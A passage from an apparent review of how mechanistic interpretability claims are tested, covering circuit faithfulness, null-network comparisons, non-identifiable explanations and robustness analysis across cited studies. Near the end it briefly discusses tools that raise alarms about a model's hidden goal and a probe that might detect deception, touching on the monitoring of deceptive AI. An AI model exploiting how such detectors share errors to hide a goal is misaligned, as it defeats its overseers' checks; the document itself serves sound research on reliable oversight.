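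They reversed 96 of the 100 mistakes, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. At that level, a typical successful selection restored the 17 input connections to a single component. A value can therefore be natural on the donor prompt and still disrupt a circuit processing another prompt.

This is good evidence that a circuit's surroundings affect its ranking, but weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes. With up to 50 attempts per pair, a search might find a selection that reverses almost any close ranking. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Held-out behaviour is an imperfect standard, because Geng and colleagues measured it with resampled surroundings too. They note that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses,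 and that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself. They don't offer restoration as a replacement for the faithfulness score, and isolating a circuit without distorting it remains an open problem.

### Circuits in sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to test by training models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task with the rest of the model held at its average value over the training data. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%.

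The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. When the researchers ablated a circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance collapsed. One circuit, which determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

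Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model, which made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This test is especially convincing because it changes only the prompt, so an artificial activation can't have caused the result.

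Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Values they regarded as equivalent were interchangeable on some tasks but not on others. Mean ablation is also a weaker test than replacing irrelevant components with any value from the training data, and in early experiments they found the stronger test much harder to pass.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm a circuit much more often than they help it, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This is plausible for a single circuit, but less reassuring when researchers use the test to choose between circuits, because the activations may harm some circuits more than others. Geng and colleagues found that mean ablation misranked between 19% and 46% of pairs in their language-model tasks, though they studied ordinary models, not sparse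 ones.

### The gap between the replacement model and the original

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so companies are unlikely to use them for their main products. To explain a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers usually study a replacement model. Gao and colleagues warn that the circuits found this way may reflect the researchers' choice of abstractions as well as the original model's mechanisms.

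Šekrst and Geld explain that even when the replacement's outputs closely match the original's, its readable parts may correspond to nothing in the original.

Error terms can hide such a mismatch. Suppose a part of the original computes $x^2$, and its replacement computes $2x$. At $x = 3$ the original gives 9 and the replacement gives 6, so researchers add an error term of 3 to make them match exactly. If they then change $x$ to 4 but keep the error term fixed, the original gives 16 and the replacement gives $8 + 3 = 11$. The correction was right only for the prompt on which they calculated it, so an attribution graph can reproduce an answer exactly and still mispredict what an intervention will do. Larger error terms leave more of the computation open to this kind of mistake.

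Researchers can catch mistakes in a replacement model by intervening on the original model. Šekrst and Geld point out that a replacement that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that the interventions don't produce.

But the direction that the researchers changed in the Dallas experiment came from the replacement model, and it may have mixed "Texas" with other things that also affect the answer. Geng and colleagues also mention research by Makelov and others, who showed that patching along a chosen direction can change a model's output through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use. The experiment would then succeed even though the explanation was wrong about the ordinary run.

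Gao and colleagues have tried to narrow the gap another way, by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations before each attention layer and each perceptron. During training, they also run hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, so the two have to match at many intermediate points and not only in the final output. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the ordinary model, whose probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on another task had a smaller effect. They call these results preliminary, and the ordinary model had only four layers.

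### Can verification and validation be kept apart?

Gao and colleagues chose the circuits that performed best under mean ablation, and then used that performance as evidence that the circuits were faithful. A circuit chosen this way may do well partly because the search adapted it to the test. This problem is older than their work, and it also arises with discovery methods that search for high faithfulness scores.

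Winsberg objects to separating verification from validation because the two are similarly entangled in climate science. Modellers start from established physics, write a program that solves the equations approximately, and compare the results with data. They then change either the equations or the method of calculation, and repeat the process until they are satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Arakawa operator as an example of equations chosen partly to cancel errors from the approximation. Winsberg concludes that nobody can say the program was verified first and the equations validated afterwards.

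When such a simulation fails, it may be impossible to tell whether the code or the model is at fault. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, calls this a Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment always tests several assumptions at once. Pronskikh thinks scientists can often avoid the problem by checking the models of basic processes separately and not changing them afterwards. If a simulation gets the heating of one accelerator component wrong, for example, they shouldn't fix it by adjusting the underlying model of the atomic nucleus, because the adjusted model may fail for other particles or materials. He also recommends simulating the same system with two or more different models. He accepts that the problem still occurs in some cases.

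In *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, Kadowaki (2022) distinguishes and rejects two claims that people in the debate often conflate: that scientists can always keep verification and validation separate, and that they must do so to get trustworthy results.

In reply to Winsberg, Beisbart argued that a simulation's history of adjustments doesn't matter if scientists can verify and validate the final version from scratch. Kadowaki agrees with the reasoning but doubts that they can always do this. For instance, the method of manufactured solutions generally needs smooth solutions, but galaxy simulations contain shock waves and other abrupt changes.

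He argues against strictly separating the two activities by describing how astrophysicists found a fault in their programs. In 2007, Agertz and colleagues simulated a dense cloud of gas in a supersonic wind. The cloud generally broke up, as theory predicted, in programs that divide space into a grid, but it tended to hold together in programs that represent the gas as particles. Researchers traced part of the problem to a numerical error that acted like surface tension between the cloud and the thinner gas around it. They used their knowledge of physics to find and describe the error, an approach that a strict separation would have discouraged.

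Kadowaki's position fits interpretability better, because researchers can't verify that a tool finds the right features before they use it on a language model, so they have to learn about the tool and the model together. But Pronskikh's advice still helps them avoid fooling themselves. Lindsey and colleagues followed part of it by fixing their labels and groups before measuring any effects. Researchers who search for circuits with mean ablation could test the results with resampling on new prompts, or check whether a differently trained replacement model leads to the same prediction.

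### When an intervention test fails

If Claude 3.5 Haiku had not answered "Sacramento", the explanation might have been wrong, but the researchers might also have chosen the features badly, or the intervention might have disrupted something else. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who look for a variable in the wrong place can miss a causal structure that is there.

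The network that adds three numbers can fail in this way. Suppose it does add $x$ and $y$ first, but stores half of the sum in each of two neurons. A researcher who knows about only one of them copies its value from the prompt 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3. The two neurons now add up to $4.5 + 1.5 = 6$ instead of 9, so the network answers $6 + 3 = 9$ instead of the predicted 12. The researcher had the right algorithm but had found only part of where the sum is stored. The answer suggests this, because 9 is halfway between the original answer, 6, and the prediction.

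Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the test at a time:

| Change to the test | What it suggests if the test now passes |
|---|---|
| Use another kind of ablation, or restore some surrounding signals | The intervention disrupted the circuit |
| Intervene on a larger group of neurons or features | The tool found only part of the location |
| Use features from a separately trained tool | The original features were poor |

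When an intervention test fails on a language model, researchers can run it on a network in which they have planted the algorithm that the explanation describes. If the test fails there too, the fault probably lies with the tool or the test. If it works there, and no reasonable change makes it work on the language model, the explanation is probably wrong.

A failure is usually harder to interpret than a success, because many things can prevent an effect, but few errors would make the model answer with the capital of California. This holds only if the researchers made the prediction in advance and didn't keep changing the test until it passed. Every extra attempt gives a wrong explanation another chance to pass, so they should report the number of attempts and confirm any success on new prompts. When Geng and colleagues restored only 5% of the groups, they found a selection that corrected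 the ranking in 72 cases, but in 12 of those cases no selection that did so also worked on the held-out prompts.

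## Testing the method on networks that lack the mechanism

A successful intervention is weak evidence for an explanation if it would probably have succeeded even if the explanation were wrong. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, built an account of evidence on this idea. She argues that a result supports a claim only if it would probably not have appeared if the claim were false, and she calls a test that meets this condition *severe*.

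Suppose true explanations pass a test 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by only $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$ if false explanations pass 90% of the time, but by $0.95/0.05 = 19$ if they pass 5% of the time. To learn how often false explanations pass, researchers have to try the test on explanations they know to be false.

The philosopher Wendy Parker applied Mayo's idea to computer simulation in 2008. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists validate simulations mainly by comparing their output with data. Parker complained that they often do little more than set the two side by side. A good match then means little, because nobody has asked how likely that match would be if the model were wrong in some important way. Interpretability researchers make a similar comparison when they print a feature's label next to passages that activate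 the feature. The label usually fits, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because whoever wrote it was looking at similar passages.

Interpretability researchers can easily make their tests more severe by running the same method on a *null network*, a network known to lack the mechanism in question, such as one with random weights. If the method gives a positive result there too, a positive result on the real network is poor evidence that it has the mechanism.

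### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis linked activity in parts of its brain to the task, but it had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 locations and a threshold of $p < 0.05$, about 500 would pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.000005 in this example.

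*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights. They found the main directions in which each layer's activations varied, and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect such weak correlations to survive it. A probe they trained on the random network also classified the sentences better than chance.

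Correcting for multiple comparisons removes only errors due to luck, but a probe can also succeed on a random network for other reasons. In a random BERT, the word "dreadful" always starts as the same arbitrary numbers, and a probe can learn that those numbers go with bad reviews. The probe then does better than guessing, and more data would only make the result more statistically significant. It would be a mistake to credit BERT's training for the difference.

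### Findings in random networks

The problem is older than today's language models. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomized the classifier's weights. At about the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover information very accurately from embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, even when those numbers were randomized.

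Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three randomized versions:

- the model as it was before training
- the model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
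- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place

They trained autoencoders on the trained and randomized versions of each Pythia model, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model describe each feature from passages that activated it. They then gave the language model passages with certain words marked and had it judge from the description whether those words had activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest model.

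As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every word, including "dreadful", a new set of random numbers each time it appeared. The scores fell to near chance. This supports the explanation that random networks do well because they treat each word consistently.

The descriptions could make a feature sound much more abstract than it was. One feature in a randomized network supposedly represented people or entities with authority over something. The passages that activated it most contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

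A different measurement did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $i$. The entropy is 0 if a feature responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In randomized networks, it tended to stay low. In the largest model, only the trained version had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. So trained networks contain something that randomized ones lack, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

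### Random features in a trained network

Researchers can also leave the target model unchanged and restrict what the tool can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. Autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay near a random starting point scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones.

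The handicapped autoencoders did just as well as the ordinary ones on a test of causal editing, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers transfer some of an autoencoder's entries from one city to another. The aim is, for example, to make the model give Japan as the country Paris is in but still give French as the language spoken there.

This handicap still let the features learn a good deal. "Near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or within about 37 degrees. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space are almost perpendicular, and a feature that moves 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. The part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature is active was also free to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which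 is still high enough to show that successful editing doesn't require learned directions.

The California swap is less open to this criticism because Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups of features in advance. In the editing test, researchers train a mask to choose whichever of more than 70,000 entries produce the desired change. But the editing test did not include transcoders, the tool used for the Dallas finding. Repeating the California swap with a transcoder whose directions are fixed at random would show how much the result depends on learned features.

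### When the map does the work

Interchange interventions can also succeed on a random network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common version in which researchers first train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then make the swap in these coordinates and convert the result back.

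Most researchers use linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, and Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, this freedom lets any algorithm fit any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that each layer has a state that produces each possible output. A powerful enough map can then perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. It can read the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and put the layer into a state that produces this answer.

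The method can score highly on a network that cannot solve the task it is tested on. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on held-out examples, while the smallest fully trained models scored lower. On a simpler task, a small random network reached over 80%.

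Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, so the comparison with random networks is informative for these maps. But researchers who use linear maps assume that networks encode information linearly, and the accuracy score can't show whether they are right. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

### Ranking the real result among null networks

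A comparison with one random network shows that something is wrong with a method, but not how unusual the real result is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical test for this:

1. Choose a score $T$ for the finding, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Run the whole analysis on the real network.
3. Create $B$ null networks and run the same analysis on each.
4. Count how many null networks score at least as high as the real one.

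The $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null networks with } T_b \geq T}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real network. If the real network were no different from the null networks, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ networks. With 20 null networks, its chance of ranking first would be 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest $p$-value the test can give.

Suppose a probe that separates true statements from false ones is right about 78% of 1,000 statements, half of them true. Guessing would get 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the probe is nearly 18 standard errors above chance. Now suppose the same analysis on 20 null networks gives a highest score of 80%, followed by 79%, 77% and lower values. Two null networks did at least as well as the real one, so

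$$p = \frac{1 + 2}{20 + 1} \approx 0.14.$$

The probe is far better than guessing, but there is little evidence that it detects anything the network learned.

Researchers who test many layers still have to correct for multiple comparisons. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$, which takes at least 239 null networks to reach. They can use fewer by making the choice of layer part of the analysis. If they score every network, including the null networks, by the accuracy at its best layer, 20 null networks are enough. The same goes for any other selection. A researcher who tried ten prompts and reported the most impressive one should do the same with every null network.

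The researchers behind *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried the test on three kinds of probe, each time with 100 null networks:

| Probe | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with null networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer far better than guessing | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Peak accuracy in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
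| Location of places, Pythia 160M | Good predictions from the embeddings alone | Final layers clearly better |

In the third experiment, the null networks kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and only about 38% after the random layers. It did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and clearly better by the end. Much of what looks like a map of the world inside the model is therefore already present in the embeddings of the place names.

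The high $p$-value in the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT's training contributed nothing. BERT's later layers had a growing advantage over the random ones, and a more sensitive score might have detected an effect of training.

The test takes little compute for probes but more for tools that need long training, because researchers have to retrain the tool on every null network. Each autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, training one on each of twenty null networks would take about 240 hours for a single layer of a small model.

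### Choosing a null

A low $p$-value rules out only the kind of network that the researchers used as a null. Each kind answers a different question:

| Null | What researchers change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | Redraw every weight | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Redraw everything except the embeddings | Does it depend on more than the embeddings? |
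| One block reset | Redraw the weights of one block of layers | Does it depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | Apply a random rotation to one layer's activations | Does it depend on particular neurons or directions? |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels to the inputs at random | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Use a copy saved earlier in training | Was the result there before the model acquired the ability? |

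Some methods can't fail some of these tests. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so a linear probe trained after the rotation can learn the rotated direction and do as well as before. A claim about a single neuron, however, should not survive the rotation. Shuffling the labels is also a weak test of a probe. Even a probe on a BERT with random weights would pass, because the activations still depend on the words, which are related to the sentence's sentiment.

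Partly trained checkpoints can be a more demanding test. Pythia 410M starts to learn the two-name task only after about 3,000 training steps, so an explanation of how it does the task should fit badly before then. With the most flexible map that Sutter and colleagues tried on this model, the fit was nearly perfect at every step, so a good fit with that map is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

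"Random weights" can mean the weights a network had before training, or weights redrawn to match the trained weights' mean and variance. Heap and colleagues found that networks with redrawn weights behaved more like the trained network than the untrained originals did, especially among larger models. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who compared the trained network only with the untrained original could mistake an effect of weight size for a learned mechanism.

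A suitable null for the Dallas finding would be a network trained to give the right capitals by memory alone, without an intermediate step for the state, because the serious alternative to two-step reasoning is that the model memorised the answer. A fully randomized network would be far too easy a test, because it wouldn't answer "Austin". If attribution graphs of the memorising network also showed a "Texas" step, and swapping it for "California" also produced "Sacramento", the experiment would not be a severe test of two-step reasoning. Building such a network is difficult, because researchers would have to make sure that it hadn't learned the two steps anyway. InterpBench's method of planting circuits might help.

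### Testing circuits against random circuits

Researchers who have found a circuit can also compare it with other circuits in the same network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* has two tests of this kind and three stricter ones that compare a circuit with an ideal:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
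- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** no connection in the circuit is superfluous. To judge this, researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and see how much the output changes. Removing a real connection should matter more.

The researchers applied these tests to two compiled circuits and four that others had found in trained transformers:

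| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Naming the right person | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The researchers could remove about half the connections from the GPT-2 circuit that handles years, and about a fifth from the one that handles names, without making either circuit much less faithful.

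A failure on these tests is more informative than a pass. Each test assumes the circuit is ideal and fails it only if the data show otherwise, so a faulty circuit can pass if there are too few data to reveal its faults. The researchers acknowledge they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. By Mayo's standard, a pass is weak evidence until someone measures that rate.

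Unlike the stricter tests, the two more flexible tests assume that a circuit fails until the evidence shows otherwise. A circuit passes the first only if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, and the second only if removing it does more damage than removing 90% of them. All four discovered circuits did well on at least some versions of these tests. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful even than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But with one kind of ablation, removing either of these two circuits did more damage than removing the entire model, so the researchers warn against relying on that measure alone.

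The toolkit by Seth and colleagues includes a similar comparison, which measures how many standard deviations a circuit lies above the average random circuit of the same size. Unlike the random circuits, though, this circuit was found by a search algorithm that may have examined thousands of connections. The best of many candidates will usually beat a typical one, even in a network with no real mechanism, so researchers should also run the algorithm on null networks and compare the circuit with the best ones it finds there.

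### What random networks really contain

A positive result on a random network isn't always an error. Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are rare, and that random networks may preserve it. Suppose an input is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists how active each feature is and most of its entries are zero. A layer that multiplies the input by random weights $W$ gives

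$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The random network's output is a sum of the same few features in new directions, so an autoencoder that recovers those features describes the network correctly. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, which may even strengthen the pattern. When Heap and colleagues passed word embeddings through a small random network, autoencoders needed fewer active features to reconstruct the output than to reconstruct the input.

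This is a good defence of claims that a network encodes something. A random BERT does encode which words are in a sentence, so a probe that reads them off gives a correct result. The defence doesn't apply to the results with flexible alignment maps, because a random Pythia model can't do the task with the two names, so a claim that it implements an algorithm for the task is false.

Researchers also shouldn't dismiss every finding that fails a comparison with random networks, because the comparison shows whether training produced the information, not whether the model uses it. A random version of Claude 3.5 Haiku would encode the word "Dallas" in its early layers, because the word is in the prompt. A probe for "Dallas" might therefore score no better on the real model than on the random version, even though the real model uses the word to reach "Austin".

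## Looking for other explanations that fit as well

Two different explanations of a network can both pass intervention tests and comparisons with null networks. If they conflict about how the network works, the tests give no reason to prefer either. A question about a network is *identifiable* if the evidence that could be gathered would single out one explanation. Many of the questions that interpretability researchers ask are not identifiable.

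### Two causes where one is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$, and the network can produce it through either A or B.

Removing either A or B alone, by setting it to 0, changes nothing because the other still carries the input. Removing both leaves the output stuck at 0. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour would find either {A} or {B}, perhaps depending on which component the software tried to remove first. The two circuits are equally small and equally accurate, but they are different explanations of the behaviour. Anyone who accepted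 {A} as the explanation would wrongly expect the behaviour to stop when A is removed.

Restoring components can reveal the redundancy. If a researcher removes both A and B and then restores only A, the output is right again, and the same happens with B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that the reverse holds for a chain in which every step is necessary, where removal finds all the components and restoration finds only the output. Researchers who try both removal and restoration are less likely to miss something.

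### Questions, explanations and error

To say exactly when explanations tie, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an interpretability task by three choices:

- the questions that an explanation should answer, with a weight for each (a probability distribution $\mu$)
- the explanations that researchers allow, such as all circuits or all linear probes
- a measure of error, $D$

The *risk* of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the questions:

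$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(a(q), a_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $a(q)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, and $a_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest risk, ignoring differences that don't matter. If even the lowest risk is high, none of the allowed explanations is good.

Suppose $X$ is 1 half the time. The table shows how often each circuit's prediction is wrong in the example with A and B:

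| Circuit | Ordinary runs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| {A} | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| {B} | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| {A, B} | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On ordinary runs alone, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} tie. If half the weight goes to ordinary runs and a quarter to each of the two interventions, {A} and {B} both have a risk of $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, and only {A, B} has a risk of 0. Adding questions can remove explanations from a tie between perfect ones but never add any.

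Explanations can fit equally well for two reasons. The first is *underspecification*, where there is too little evidence to tell them apart, as with the probe that could be detecting either deception or tone. This mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders. The suggested remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity. More varied data would also help.

In *overdetermination*, the network really has several causes, each sufficient on its own. This mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and the remedy is to run more targeted interventions. Allowing fewer explanations can make the problem worse. A rule that admits only the smallest circuits would keep {A} and {B} and reject {A, B}, the only correct answer. The interventions to try are obvious in this tiny network, but in a language model a redundant pathway may be active only in some contexts,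 and finding an intervention that exposes it is an open problem.

### How many explanations fit a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

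A neuron can be interpreted in several ways because someone has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as on, but AND if only 2 does.

Méloux and colleagues also tried starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

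As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models use the same components for a great many tasks, so they may also have fewer readings. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

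These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different places. They also didn't limit the count to minimal circuits, so a circuit and a slightly larger version of it count separately. The perfect scores for two different algorithms in one network are harder to dismiss.

### Rival circuits in language models

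Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether small changes to an experiment produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran circuit discovery on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. They resampled each dataset 100 times and compared the resulting circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 with resampled data and about 0.80 with reworded prompts.

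Changing the method could matter more. On the task of choosing a later year, two versions of EAP-IG differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they inserted when patching. They produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

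Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that instability doesn't prove a question has no unique answer, because it can also come from too few prompts or from approximation errors. On the task with two names, their Llama circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts or more, so differences between these poor circuits are not evidence that several good ones exist. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8.

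Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternative circuits that also fit well. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the two-name task in GPT-2, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each ranked the right name above the other every time with the rest of the model set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, though this is about twice as many as chance would produce.

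If these circuits were independent in the way A and B are, removing one should leave the other working. But when Chen and colleagues removed either one, GPT-2 gave the right name only 46% of the time using the remaining 31,000 or so connections. The two circuits probably depend on something they share. The search may also have assembled a circuit that can do the task in a way GPT-2 normally doesn't.

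They found a closer match to the A-or-B network among the connections that many of their circuits shared. Three connections form a path from the input through one perceptron and one attention head to the output, and this path alone produced the right name 87% of the time. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing.

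More detailed questions reduced the number of competing explanations, as the risk framework would suggest. Chen and colleagues also ran a different discovery method with two objectives. The two least similar circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when circuits only had to prefer the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested questions much like the Dallas prompt on three models with one to two billion parameters. In one, the model had to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz ran the model on the simpler question of which country that is, then copied the values of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the original question. The model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Copying the values of random neurons never had this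 effect.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The full group changed the model's preference in 28 cases across the three models, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change alone. Such pairs were more common when the model's initial confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. The California swap could have alternatives of the same kind.

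There is some evidence of redundancy in bigger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions a 2024 result in which several interchangeable pathways in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote the answer at the same time.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Researchers might hope that different methods will agree on one explanation. People who build simulations often rely on such agreement. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that because every model simplifies, a result deserves belief when models that simplify in different ways all produce it.

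The philosopher Michael Weisberg later set out the steps of such a robustness analysis. Scientists find a result that several models share, identify the common structure that produces it, and see how much they can change the models before the result disappears. In his main example, prey grow at rate $r$, predators die at rate $m$, $a$ measures how easily predators catch prey, and $b$ measures how well they turn food into offspring. The average populations of prey and predators are

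$$V = \frac{m}{ab}, \qquad P = \frac{r}{a}.$$

A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so prey become more common and predators rarer. The same happens in models where crowding slows prey growth, so the result doesn't depend on the unrealistic assumption of unlimited growth. Ryan Muldoon argued in 2007 that robustness analysis can also answer the complaint that simulations are too complicated to verify. Two programs that different people wrote separately are unlikely to contain the same bug.

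Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993 that agreement guarantees a result only if at least one of the models is true. If all of them contain the same false assumption, they may agree because of it. Climate models can easily share a false assumption, because research centres borrow code from one another and use similar approximations for clouds, which are often smaller than a grid cell. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 climate models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

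The invented search for hidden goals shows how much independence matters. There, one alarm raised the probability of a hidden goal from 2% to 16%, and a second alarm from an independent tool raised it to 62%. Now suppose that the second tool gives the same verdict as the first in a share $s$ of cases, whatever the truth, and judges independently in the rest. After two alarms, the probability is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9\,[s + 0.9(1-s)]}{0.02 \times 0.9\,[s + 0.9(1-s)] + 0.98 \times 0.1\,[s + 0.1(1-s)]}.$$

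| Share of copied verdicts | Probability of a hidden goal after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 16% |

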